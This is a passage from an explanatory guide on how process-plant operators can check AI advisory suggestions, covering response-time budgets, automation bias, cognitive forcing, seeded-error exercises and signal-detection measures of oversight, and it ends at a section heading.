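Operators' authority to reject a suggestion depends partly on the screen. "Reject" should take one press, like "accept", and neither button should look like one with more drastic effects. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes, among other mishaps, a participant on the formaldehyde plant simulator who tried to close a window but pressed the emergency shutdown because both buttons were blue. Operators' authority also depends on managers. If operators have to justify production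 lost by refusing advice, but never have to justify accepting it, they will learn to accept it.

The tool should never treat silence as approval. Several of the simulator's users did not notice a suggestion at once, and many overlooked the button for acknowledging it, so an unanswered suggestion may be unread. If the tool can act after approval, its request for approval should expire. If doing nothing is dangerous, the plant needs automatic protection that doesn't wait for an answer.

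### A time budget

Suppose a pump drives cooling water through a filter and around reactor R-3. The flow falls, the reactor heats up, and a high-temperature alarm sounds ten minutes before the trip. The tool diagnoses a failing pump and suggests switching to the standby pump. But a blocked filter would also reduce the flow, and then the standby pump would not help. The pressure between the pump and the filter is low if the pump is failing and high if the filter is blocked. The only gauge that shows this pressure is on the pipe, and a field operator needs five minutes to reach it and report back.

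| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| From alarm to trip | 10 |
| Process recovers after the action | −4 |
| Operator notices the alarm | −1 |
| Tool produces its suggestion | −0.5 |
| Operator carries out the action | −1 |
| Left for checking | 3.5 |

The gauge reading arrives a minute and a half too late to prevent the trip. An operator who presses "confirm" in time must do so without the reading, so pressing the button doesn't verify the suggestion. Sending someone to the gauge before the tool has finished saves only half a minute. The reading then arrives six minutes after the alarm, the operator completes the switch at seven minutes, and the process recovers at 11, one minute after the trip.

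Bridges and colleagues use a similar calculation, which gives R-3 an allowable response time of six minutes (ten minutes to the trip minus four for recovery). They want this time to exceed five minutes if operators can find the fault from the control room and ten if someone has to go into the plant. For the decision alone, they allow five minutes in a simple process with an unmistakable alarm and a written guide, and ten in a complex one. Even without a tool, the response to R-3 would take at least seven minutes (one to notice, five to decide and one to act), which is too slow. These allowances are conventions that draw on 1983 estimates for nuclear control rooms, which put the chance of a correct diagnosis at 90% after ten minutes and 99% after 40.

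A plant can measure how long its own operators take to check a suggestion. *ATIM* (2026) models how long operators take to act on nuclear control-room screens. In that study, participants read a written procedure and verified values on a simulated display while software recorded their mouse movements and response times. The time allowed for a check should be enough for a slow one on a difficult shift, since many checks take longer than the average.

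### Four ways to fix the budget

Alarm limits should leave operators enough time for the defined response, according to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* If the R-3 alarm sounded a minute and a half earlier, the reading would arrive just in time. Meeting the consultants' ten-minute minimum would take more than four extra minutes. As with the tank, the drawback would be more alarms from harmless swings.

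A remote pressure sensor could cut the time needed to take the reading from five minutes to about half a minute, leaving the operator three minutes to think about it, but it costs money and needs maintenance. The plant also has to decide whether the tool may use the new sensor. The tool's diagnoses would probably improve, but a sensor fault could then mislead both the tool and the operator. For serious upsets, keeping one good sensor out of the tool's inputs may be worth some loss of accuracy.

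The plant can also approve in advance a protective action that engineers have tested and found safe whatever the cause. On R-3 this could be cutting the reactor's feed, which reduces the heat. Suppose the operator cuts the feed two minutes after the alarm, and this halves the rate of temperature rise from minute six onwards. The trip then moves from minute 10 to minute 14. A field operator sent at minute two reports at minute seven, two minutes before the operator has to decide about the pump. The plant loses some production with each cut, occasionally for a false alarm.

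Finally, the tool can flag abnormal readings without recommending an action. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people chose between medical and police help in mental health emergencies. Recommendations from a biased AI swayed both groups, but the same advice presented as descriptive flags did not. On R-3, a flag might read "cooling flow 40% below normal". The tool should also leave out the cause, because people in the space-capsule experiments followed wrong diagnoses even when they came without a recommendation. This removes a source of error but doesn't give the operator more time.

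For R-3, the feed cut is the best immediate remedy because it helps under either cause, and the remote sensor is the best lasting one. If no remedy is practical, the plant needs faster automatic protection, which Bridges and colleagues also list as a substitute when people cannot complete a response in time.

### Why explanations can raise acceptance of wrong advice

Explaining a suggestion may not help operators check it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found on three datasets that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found the same with explanations written by language models when they gave 308 people difficult factual questions, each with an answer prepared in advance.

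| Shown with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links to sources | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

The high agreement with wrong answers is partly due to the questions, which the team had chosen because most people got them wrong. The explanations still increased that agreement slightly. Such an explanation supports the answer the model has already given, and readers can mistake fluency and detail for competence. It also leaves them less curious. Among people shown a right answer without sources, 71% said they would ask a follow-up question when it had no explanation, but only 28% when it had one.

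Links to sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by ten percentage points, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Those who did were right more often when the model was wrong (37%, against 24% for the others), but they spent about twice as long on each question. Because they chose to open the links, part of their advantage may come from being more careful people.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five experiments with 731 people, which suggest that explanations reduce reliance on wrong advice only if checking the advice takes less effort than doing the task unaided. For R-3, a link that opens the pressure reading beside its normal range meets this condition, but a paragraph about pump wear does not.

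Showing operators contrary evidence also has some support. Participants in the study by Kim and colleagues agreed with 83% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent, but with 70% when it contradicted itself. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and those answers may have been less convincing for other reasons. Still, the operator's screen should prominently show any contradiction between instruments, and a language model should not be allowed to play it down. The objection is that operators will learn to skip caveats if the tool attaches a weak one to every suggestion.

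### Asking for the operator's diagnosis first

Designers can also make people think before they see the advice, which psychologists call cognitive forcing. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) compared three versions, in which people gave their own answer first, clicked a button to request the advice, or waited 30 seconds for it. The online participants looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. When the simulated AI chose the wrong ingredient, participants followed it in 64% of answers if the advice appeared at once, and in 48% with cognitive forcing.

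Forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. With forcing, 27% of answers were right when the advice was wrong, compared with 49% from people who had no AI. The three versions of forcing did not differ significantly, so the study does not establish which is best. Participants found the system more complex with forcing, rating its complexity 2.95 out of 5 instead of 2.64. The more people liked a system, the worse they did when its advice was wrong. Operators' complaints are therefore a poor reason to drop a forcing step, but they do justify keeping it short.

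The order of steps matters more under time pressure. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues gave 316 people logic puzzles about prescribing medicine to sick aliens.

| Under time pressure | Seconds per puzzle | Wrong advice followed | Answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice first | 41 | 59% | 74% |
| Own answer first | 55 | 44% | 76% |

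Answering before seeing the advice took a third longer and reduced reliance on wrong advice, but overall accuracy hardly changed. One possible reason is that people who have committed to an answer also resist good advice. Without time pressure, the two orders did not differ significantly on any of the three measures.

On R-3, the extra step need not add any time, because the operator can choose a cause from a short list during the half minute the tool takes to run. Amazu and colleagues also recommend that operators use their own judgement first and see the suggestion only if they ask for it, though they base this on what they observed, not on a comparison. In their study, some participants turned to the AI only when they no longer had time to work through the procedure, which is when they were least able to check its suggestions. Showing the suggestion automatically after the operator's own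 diagnosis avoids this.

There is weaker evidence that questions about the suggestion itself help. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans for writing tasks. Some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, others had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and a control group got no questions. People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who got the what-if questions, although participants rated the what-if questions as more helpful. But neither kind of question was significantly better than none. In a model that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the group that looked for assumptions had lower odds of judging a draft correctly than the control group.

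Forcing can also fail when the decision is serious. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and three forcing methods did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models, mentions work in which forcing made automation bias worse. None of these experiments involved a control room. The evidence is good enough to justify a one-tap diagnosis when an alarm has several plausible causes and the operator has a few minutes to spare, but the step would only cause delay for an alarm with a single practised response.

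### Other choices on the screen

The full alarm list should stay visible so the operator can notice what a summary has left out, but it can also distract. During the alarm flood in the formaldehyde simulator, the supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, and none of them dealt only with that alarm. The list should therefore stay in its usual place, sorted by priority and separate from the advice.

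Naming a second possible cause gives the operator an alternative to test. Each added cause takes time to read, though, and a long list can make every cause look equally likely. For R-3, two causes and the instrument reading that distinguishes them are enough. The experiments on explanations did not test this format, so a plant should try it with its own operators.

A confidence figure is of limited use in checking a suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* reports that telling people how confident the AI was when it was unsure made no significant difference. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) concludes that the AI's confidence is not enough to help people judge when to trust it. A wrong diagnosis marked "90%" looks the same as a right one. If plant staff have checked the figure against the plant's own upsets, "right in 18 of 20 similar cases" is easier to interpret, but it cannot replace an instrument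 reading.

Abstention protects operators from the tool's weakest advice but leaves them without help on the hardest cases. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Noti and Chen in which people did better when they saw advice only on questions where the AI was more likely to be right than they were. But in the untimed alien puzzles, people who got advice first on only some puzzles followed wrong advice more often than people who always got it first. The difference disappeared under time pressure. When the tool abstains, it should display "no diagnosis" and the reason, because an operator could take an empty panel to mean that nothing is wrong.

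Operators' reasons for rejecting a suggestion help engineers correct the tool. But if only a rejection needs a reason, accepting becomes the quickest way to clear the screen. It is fairer to have operators tap the reading that decided their choice, whether they accept or reject, and to leave any written comment until the process upset is over.

A second person offers the most protection against a severe mistake. If each person fails on one in ten demands, the usual rate and one that HSE also gives as typical, both would fail only one time in 100 if their errors were independent. Joint failure is more likely when both read the same recommendation on the same screen, because their errors are then not independent. Coordination also causes errors. In the scheme used by Bridges and colleagues, the estimated error rate doubles when a task needs more than one person and triples when the plant has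 no standard for spoken communication. The second person should check separate readings and form a diagnosis before hearing the first person's opinion.

### Matching the check to the action

The depth of the check should depend on how much harm a wrong action could do and how easily the operator could undo it. If operators have to follow the full procedure for every suggestion, they will soon click through it without checking.

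| If the action is wrong | Example | Check before acting |
|---|---|---|
| Mild harm, easily undone | Raise the cooling flow slightly | One separate reading |
| Mild harm, hard to undo | Send a batch to the waste tank | A reading that rules out the main rival cause |
| Serious harm, easily undone | Switch cooling pumps | Own diagnosis first, a decisive reading, and a set time for switching back |
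| Serious harm, hard to undo | Restart the feed after a loss of cooling | All of these, plus a second person with separate evidence |

Whether an action is easy to undo depends on the time left. Reversing a wrong pump switch on R-3 takes another minute, and the process then needs four minutes to recover. Late in the upset, the switch therefore belongs in the last row.

The table is for actions that keep the plant running. A shutdown is also expensive and hard to undo, but an operator in doubt should be able to order one immediately and alone.

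### Training, handover and loss of the tool

Operators can check advice only on faults they know how to handle themselves. Bridges and colleagues want every operator on every shift, including those who cover absences, to train on each alarm response that counts as protection. They describe drills at three chemical companies in which a supervisor or engineer gave an operator a card naming a critical alarm and timed the response. In 98 drills on 12 alarms, every operator took the right action in time. The average times for the 12 alarms ranged from 2.2 to 7 minutes, and the time limits ranged from 10 to 30 minutes. Each drill took less than 15 minutes. The drills did not test whether operators would have noticed the alarm, and they did not involve an AI tool. A plant with such a tool can use the same cards with the tool switched off to find out whether operators can still respond correctly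 and in time without it.

The consultants also estimate how much practice is enough. They start from a best-case error rate of 0.0008 and multiply it by

(250/n)^0.6 + 0.4 × (n/1000)²,

where *n* is the number of times a year that an operator practises the response or carries it out in earnest. Once a year gives an error rate of 2.2%, and four times a year gives 1%. Poor conditions multiply these rates. A 12-hour working day raises them fivefold, to 11% and 5%, and the plant may claim the alarm as a protection layer only if the rate is no higher than 10%. Barely adequate time multiplies the rate by ten. The factors come from nuclear methods and the consultancy's own data, so the results are rough, but they suggest that an annual drill may not be enough for people on long shifts.

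Lectures about bias are a less dependable form of training. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which such training reduced mental health professionals' errors in written cases, and another study in which it did not help medical students. Operators would probably benefit more from rehearsing particular checks, such as telling a failing pump from a blocked filter. Amazu and colleagues add that operators need retraining after each update, especially when it changes the terms on the screen.

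At shift handover, an unconfirmed suggestion can be mistaken for a fact. If the outgoing operator accepts "pump failing" and writes it in the log, the incoming operator may never ask whether anyone confirmed it. The handover should list each open suggestion as accepted, rejected or unanswered, along with the reading behind the decision and whether the action has worked. For any suggestion still unconfirmed, the incoming operator should repeat the reading that would confirm it or rule it out. The incoming operator also needs to know which alarms are shelved and whether the tool has had faults.

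The tool may also fail during an upset, perhaps because a flood of data overloads it. A frozen screen is more dangerous than a blank one, since an old suggestion can look current. Each suggestion should show the time of its data and disappear when that data is out of date. The plant should also set a deadline after which operators carry on without advice. On R-3, if a suggestion takes two minutes to appear instead of half a minute, the time left to check it falls from 3.5 minutes to two.

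Alarms, trends and written procedures must not depend on the tool. Bridges and colleagues recommend a troubleshooting guide that opens from the control system with one click and covers the immediate action, how to tell whether the alarm is real, how to find and fix the cause, and how to bypass the problem. A plant should also keep enough staff on each shift to handle an upset with the guide alone. If managers have cut a post because the tool saves work, the crew will be one person short when the tool fails.

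### One suggestion from display to confirmed effect

Suppose the plant has installed the remote pressure sensor on R-3 and kept it out of the tool's inputs. The high-temperature alarm sounds at minute zero. The operator notices it within a minute, sees that the cooling flow is low, and taps "pump" on the list of possible causes while the tool is working.

At a minute and a half, the tool also suggests switching to the standby pump, and it lists the low flow and a similar upset in April as evidence. It shows a blocked filter as another possible cause and says that the pressure upstream of the filter would distinguish between the two. The operator has until minute five to start the switch.

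The pressure is normally 4 bar. By minute two the operator has opened the trend, which shows 5.5 bar and rising. A failing pump could not cause this rise, so the operator's first idea and the tool's suggestion are both wrong. The operator presses "reject" and taps the pressure reading as the reason. In the troubleshooting guide, the instruction for a blocked filter is to open the bypass around it.

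Before opening the bypass, the operator notes that the flow should recover within one minute and the temperature should stop rising within four minutes. This matters because some people using the formaldehyde simulator could not tell whether their actions were working, and replaced the recommended steps with others that were sometimes wrong. If the flow does not recover, the operator will stop the reactor's feed.

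The bypass is open at minute four. Half a minute later the flow is back to normal, and at minute seven the temperature begins to fall. With water flowing through the bypass, a maintenance crew can isolate the filter and look inside. The operator records the blocked filter as the confirmed cause only after the crew finds it clogged.

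## Measuring whether the check catches errors

The operator in the R-3 example rejected a wrong suggestion because a pressure reading contradicted it. The plant cannot tell from one such case, or from a checklist, how often its crews would do the same. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with experiments as ways to test the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. A checklist might cover whether operators know that people tend to trust such tools too much, and whether there is a stop button. A plant could tick both boxes even if its operators accepted every wrong suggestion. An experiment can show whether people detect wrong outputs and override them, but it costs more and needs staff who can design it and interpret the results. An experiment is also closer to the definition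 used by EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, under which oversight is effective if it has a tangible good effect on outcomes.

### Why the acceptance rate misleads

Suppose two crews each judge 200 suggestions on a simulator. The instructors know that 160 of the suggestions are right and 40 are wrong.

| | Crew one | Crew two |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted | 152 of 160 | 144 of 160 |
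| Wrong suggestions accepted | 24 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Acceptance rate | 88% | 76% |
| Errors caught | 40% | 80% |
| Correct decisions overall | 84% | 88% |

Crew one let through three times as many errors, but a manager who saw only the acceptance rates might think it makes better use of the tool. The tool is right 80% of the time, so a crew with perfect judgement would accept 80% of its suggestions. A crew that accepted 80% at random would have the same acceptance rate but catch only a fifth of the errors.

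The share of correct decisions also hides most of the difference between the crews, because most suggestions are right. A crew that accepted every suggestion would still score 80%. Separate counts of the wrong and right suggestions each crew rejected are more useful. Crew two accepted 16 fewer wrong suggestions than crew one and rejected 8 more right ones. It therefore did better unless rejecting a right suggestion does more than twice as much harm as accepting a wrong one.

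### Discrimination and willingness to accept

Crew two may have caught more errors because it was better at recognising them or because it was more suspicious of everything. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI. Let H be the share of wrong suggestions that a crew rejects (its hits) and F the share of right suggestions that it rejects (its false alarms). Then

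d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The value d′ measures how well the crew distinguishes correct suggestions from wrong ones, and it is zero if the crew cannot tell them apart. The criterion c measures how much evidence of an error the crew requires before it rejects a suggestion, so a crew with a higher c is more willing to accept.

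For crew one, d′ = −0.25 + 1.64 = 1.39 and c = 0.95. For crew two, d′ = 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 and c = 0.22. Crew two was better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones and less willing to accept suggestions overall. If crew one became suspicious enough to catch 80% of the errors without improving its discrimination, it would also reject 29% of the right suggestions, or about 47 of 160. Crew two rejected only 16. Crew one needs better evidence or more practice, because a reminder to be careful would mostly make it reject good advice. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models as overseers, makes the same point about single accuracy scores, which can rise because of either sharper judgement or greater suspicion, though these have opposite implications for design.

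A recommendation can shift people's criterion, meaning how much evidence they need before saying yes, without changing their accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked alone, some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and others could explore the evidence but got no recommendation. Accuracy did not differ significantly, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that the theme was present. Those who explored the evidence had roughly the same criterion as people working alone, but took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation.

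Participants who knew more about the task discriminated better, but their criterion did not differ significantly from that of participants who knew less. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible to the shift as novices. But their participants were members of the public, so the study is weak evidence about licensed operators.

The best criterion for accepting a suggestion depends partly on whether the operator or the AI is more accurate. In the model from *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a tendency to accept improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person and can worsen them when the AI is less accurate. Plant managers also have to consider the harm each mistake can do, so they may want operators to reject suggestions more readily when the action is hard to undo.

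A perfect score needs a correction, because z(100%) is infinite. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) uses a common one, which replaces 100% with (n − 0.5)/n for n trials. A crew that catches 10 out of 10 errors then counts as catching 95%, while one that catches 40 out of 40 counts as catching 98.75% and gets a higher d′. Plants should therefore compare crews only on exercises of the same length.

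### Running a seeded-error exercise

Instructors can measure these rates only if they know which suggestions are wrong, so they have to insert some wrong ones. Airports do something similar with threat image projection. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that software adds stored pictures of guns or bombs to X-ray images of real baggage, which gives screeners more frequent feedback than they could get from real threats, because those are rare.

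A plant must seed errors only on a simulator with no connection to its controls. A false image in baggage screening may delay one bag, but a plant operator who believes a false diagnosis may close a real valve. Operators who knew about the tests might also dismiss a real warning as another test.

The errors should be ones the tool could plausibly make, and the best source is its own mistakes from replays and shadow mode. For R-3, the instructors could have it identify the pump as the cause when the filter is blocked, cite an outdated procedure, or name a valve on the neighbouring reactor. The tool should write the explanation so that clumsy wording does not reveal the error. The simulator must also show the evidence that contradicts the suggestion. If operators without the tool cannot diagnose the fault either, the exercise mainly tests their knowledge of the fault rather than how well they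 check advice.

Some exercises should test omissions, for example by leaving a separate compressor alarm out of a summary. The operator then has no wrong suggestion to reject, so instructors should record whether the operator finds the missing alarm in time and report the result separately from d′.

How often errors occur affects what share of them people miss. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. When the target appeared in 1% of images instead of 50%, the share of targets they missed rose from 7% to 30%. The effect also occurs with baggage and medical images. Reading a gauge to test a diagnosis is a different task, but operators may well become less alert in the same way when wrong advice is rare. In the example with two crews, one suggestion in five was wrong.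 If the real tool is wrong one time in twenty, the exercise probably makes both crews look better at catching errors than they would be at work.

Testing operators with errors at a realistic frequency takes a long time. If 5% of suggestions are wrong, an exercise needs 1,200 suggestions to include 60 wrong ones. At five minutes per suggestion, that is 100 hours, or five hours for each of 20 operators, who would see an average of three errors each. A plant that cannot spare the time can raise the error rate and treat the result as optimistic. Some sessions should contain no errors, so that operators do not learn to expect one.

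Exercises may measure how well the check catches errors without improving it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven ways to help people find rare targets, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

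Operators should know beforehand that an exercise may contain wrong advice, but not when it will appear. A rejection counts as a catch only if it comes early enough for the plant to respond. Instructors should record unanswered suggestions and rejections made for a mistaken reason separately from catches.

In the debriefing, the instructor first asks what the operator saw and why the suggestion seemed right or wrong, because the operator's answer may change after learning whether it was correct. The instructor then identifies every seeded error and shows the reading that exposed it. Without this step, an operator could leave the simulator still believing a wrong suggestion, such as replacing the pump when the filter is blocked.

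### Operator alone, tool alone, and both together

Plant staff also need to know whether the operator and tool do better together than either does alone. They can test this with three sets of simulated upsets. Operators handle one set without the tool and another with it, and software carries out the tool's suggestions unchecked in the third. Because an operator who has already solved an upset may remember the solution, the sets need different upsets of similar difficulty.

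Research in other fields suggests that a person and an AI working together often do better than the person alone, but not better than the stronger of the two alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that pairs did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the stronger member alone by 0.23. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found the same pattern in 420 papers on generative AI, where pairs did better than people alone by 0.53 and worse than the stronger member alone by 0.35.

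The newer figures need some caution because AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The comparison is also slightly biased, because the better of two measured scores is more likely to have benefited from luck.

In the 2024 analysis, pairs of a person and an AI did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger, and better than either alone when the person was stronger. For example, an AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and the pair with 69%. On bird pictures, the AI's accuracy was again 73%, people's was 81%, and the pair's was 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

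A crew can also catch an error and then fail to find the right response. In the example, the tool alone is right 160 times out of 200. Suppose a crew that rejects a right suggestion always does something worse. If crews find the right response after half of their justified rejections, crew one reaches 152 + 8 = 160 and crew two reaches 144 + 16 = 160, so neither improves on the tool. If they find it only a quarter of the time, the totals are 156 and 152, and crew two, which catches more errors, does worse. If they find it three-quarters of the time, the totals are 164 and 168. An exercise should therefore continue until the plant is stable or has tripped, rather than end when the operator presses "reject".

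A lower total alone does not justify removing the operator. The plant may have good reasons not to let the tool act alone, and harmful outcomes need to be counted separately, as in tests of the tool. The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this finding is exploratory. It fits the design for R-3, in which the operator checks a sensor the tool does not use.

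### How many wrong suggestions are enough

A short exercise can show that a check is poor, but it cannot show that the check is good. If a crew misses none of *n* independent wrong suggestions, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate *m* follows from

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05.

If a crew catches all 60 wrong suggestions in an exercise, the upper limit on its miss rate is about 5%. If the exercise has only 10 and the crew catches them all, the limit is about 26%, so a crew with a perfect score could still be missing one error in four. A single miss in 60 raises the limit to about 8%. With one miss, the exercise would need 93 wrong suggestions to support a miss rate below 5%.

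These limits assume that each answer is independent, but ten answers from one operator are not ten separate pieces of evidence about the whole staff. Suppose six operators judge ten wrong suggestions each, and answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.2. The 60 answers are then worth roughly

60 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) = 21

independent ones, and the limit after no misses rises from 5% to about 13%. It is better to test more operators on fewer errors each.

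Comparing crews takes even more data. Crew one caught 16 of its 40 errors, which is compatible with a true catch rate of 25 to 57%. The range for crew two is 64 to 91%. The ranges don't overlap, so crew two very probably catches more errors. But the 95% range for the difference in d′ runs from about zero to 1.5, so even 200 suggestions per crew are barely enough to show that crew two is better at telling wrong suggestions from correct ones.

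### What a year of operation can show

Records from normal operation show how real operators respond to real upsets, but they contain few wrong suggestions. If a tool makes 400 suggestions a year and 5% are wrong, there are only 20 wrong ones to study. If operators follow 12 of those, the true miss rate could be anywhere from 36 to 81%. Serious upsets provide even less data. With ten a year, one suggestion in each and the same error rate, there would be one wrong suggestion every two years on average, and collecting 60 would take about 120 years.

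Plant staff also don't know which suggestions were wrong. They tend to investigate a suggestion when someone rejects it or a problem follows, so many harmless misses go unnoticed. In the example, operators caught 8 errors and missed 12. If reviewers find all 8 catches but only 3 of the misses, they will calculate a catch rate of 73% instead of the true 40%. Reviewing a random sample of accepted suggestions reduces this bias. But if operators accepted all 380 correct suggestions along with the 12 wrong ones, a sample of 100 would contain only about three wrong ones.

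### When the tool and the operator fail together

A plant might combine the two rates by multiplication. If 5% of suggestions are wrong and operators miss 60% of the errors, then

0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03,

so operators would follow wrong advice in 3% of cases. This is correct if the 60% describes the errors the tool actually makes. It can be far too low if the figure comes from an exercise that spread its errors evenly over easy and hard upsets, because the tool's real errors are likely to cluster in the hard ones.

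| | Share of suggestions | Suggestions that are wrong | Errors that operators miss | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine upsets | 75% | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| Hard upsets | 25% | 14% | 90% | 12.6% |
| Simple average | 100% | 5% | 60% | 3.9% |

The averages are the same as before, but operators now follow wrong advice in 3.9% of cases overall and in about one in eight cases during hard upsets. A failed sensor can mislead the tool and the operator at once. An unfamiliar fault may be missing from both the training data and the operator's experience. An alarm flood overloads the tool's input and leaves the operator less time to check. Exercises need to include enough hard upsets for their results to be reported separately.

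### Indirect signs in the logs

Between exercises, a plant can look for signs of poor checking in its logs. For example, the formaldehyde simulator described in *Experiment data* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) records each recommendation, whether the operator adopted it, and which screens and procedures the operator opened.

The time an operator takes to accept a suggestion is most informative when it is very short. If the decisive pressure trend takes ten seconds to open and the operator accepts after three, the operator probably did not check the trend, unless it was already on the screen. A long delay proves little because the operator may have been on the phone. A record of opened screens also proves little, because many people in the space-capsule experiments opened all the contrary evidence and still followed the wrong advice.

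The reasons operators give for accepting suggestions are more useful if reviewers compare them with the process data. An operator who tapped "pressure normal" when the gauge showed an abnormal 5.5 bar either misread it or pressed the button out of habit. An operator who gives the same reason for 200 acceptances is probably also acting out of habit.

Reversals of accepted suggestions can reveal errors that the first check missed. If an operator accepts a suggestion to switch pumps and switches back ten minutes later, the reason is worth investigating. But some reversals only reflect a change in the process, and a low reversal rate may mean that nobody noticed the mistakes.

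Plants can test these signs on the simulator. If operators who accept suggestions within five seconds miss far more of the seeded errors in the simulator, it is sensible to review live-plant cases that were accepted quickly. Until then, reviewers can use the logs to choose which cases to read, but not to calculate a catch rate.

### Predicting success from operators' behaviour

Amazu and colleagues tested whether data of this kind could predict which participants would handle an upset successfully. Their models used the type of upset, the support each person had, response times, and counts of alarms, acknowledgements and opened screens. A Bayesian network predicted the outcome correctly in 89.5% of test cases, and a logistic regression in 86%. The network identified 78% of the failures, and 84% of its predictions of failure were correct.

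These results are less impressive when compared with simpler predictions. On average, 59 of the 82 test cases were successes, so a program that always predicted success would be right 72% of the time. A rule that predicted failure in the alarm flood and success in the two tank faults would be right about 82% of the time, as calculated from the network's success rates. The other data therefore added perhaps seven or eight percentage points of accuracy.

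Part of that gain may come from information about the outcome itself. The number of alarms was the strongest predictor in the network, but the team counted alarms over the whole run. In the alarm flood, a run was classed as a failure if it set off the reactor's very-high-temperature alarm, and the alarm count included that alarm. A control room would need a prediction before the reactor overheated, so the models would have to work with data from the first few minutes.

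Operators' own behaviour contributed much less. Acknowledgements and opened screens carried some information in the network, but the method could not use the time until operators first took manual control. The models also predicted whether people handled the upset, not whether they would catch wrong advice, so a plant cannot use these accuracy figures as evidence that it could detect a failing check from its logs.

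### Workload and situation awareness

Workload and situation-awareness measures can help explain why operators miss errors. If most misses occur when NASA-TLX workload scores are high, the crew may need fewer tasks or more time. A low score is harder to interpret, because the tool may have made the work easier or the operator may have stopped thinking about the process.

Questions during the exercise are a more direct test of situation awareness. An instructor could ask, "What will the pressure before the filter do if the pump is failing?" Everyone should get the same question at the same point, and the person who scores the answers should not know who had the tool. In the formaldehyde experiment, supervisors questioned most participants at about the 6th, 8th and 12th minutes, but questioned those with AI advice right after particular actions. This difference in timing is another reason to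 doubt the lower scores in that group.

Questionnaires given after the exercise can be biased by its outcome. When Amazu and colleagues added them to the logistic regression, people's ratings of their own situation awareness strongly predicted success. But participants gave these ratings after the fault, and someone who has just watched a reactor overheat is likely to give a low one. Adding the questionnaires also did not improve the regression's overall accuracy, which was 84%.

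The team also recorded eye movements, pulse and skin conductance. Eye tracking can show that an operator never looked at a gauge, but it can't show that an operator who did look understood the reading. Operators may find such devices intrusive in daily work, so the devices are better suited to occasional simulator studies.

### Scores as targets and as surveillance

Any of these measures loses much of its value when managers turn it into a target. If they reward a high acceptance rate, operators will accept more wrong advice. If they demand that crews catch 80% of errors, crew one can comply by rejecting nearly a third of the right suggestions. Operators given a minimum checking time learn to wait before they press the button, and those required to open a set number of screens learn to do so without reading them.

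Individual scores are also too uncertain to judge people by. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that at airports with threat image projection, screeners whose monthly performance falls below a set standard must take remedial training. If a plant gave each operator ten seeded errors and required seven catches, an operator who catches 80% of errors in the long run would fail about one exercise in eight by chance. Over four exercises in a year, that operator would have a 40% chance of failing at least one.

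Operators who expect their logs to count against them have good reason to hide doubts, avoid reversing a decision or choose the safest-looking reason from the list. The plant then loses the information it needs to fix the tool. The plant does better to report results for the whole staff, give individual results only to the operator and the trainer, and agree in advance on who may see the logs and when it deletes them. Managers must still act if someone can't do the job safely, but they can assess that openly, with announced drills on the alarm responses every operator has to know. When several operators miss the same seeded error, the plant should look first at the screen, the available evidence and the time operators had.

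## Recording, auditing and changing the system

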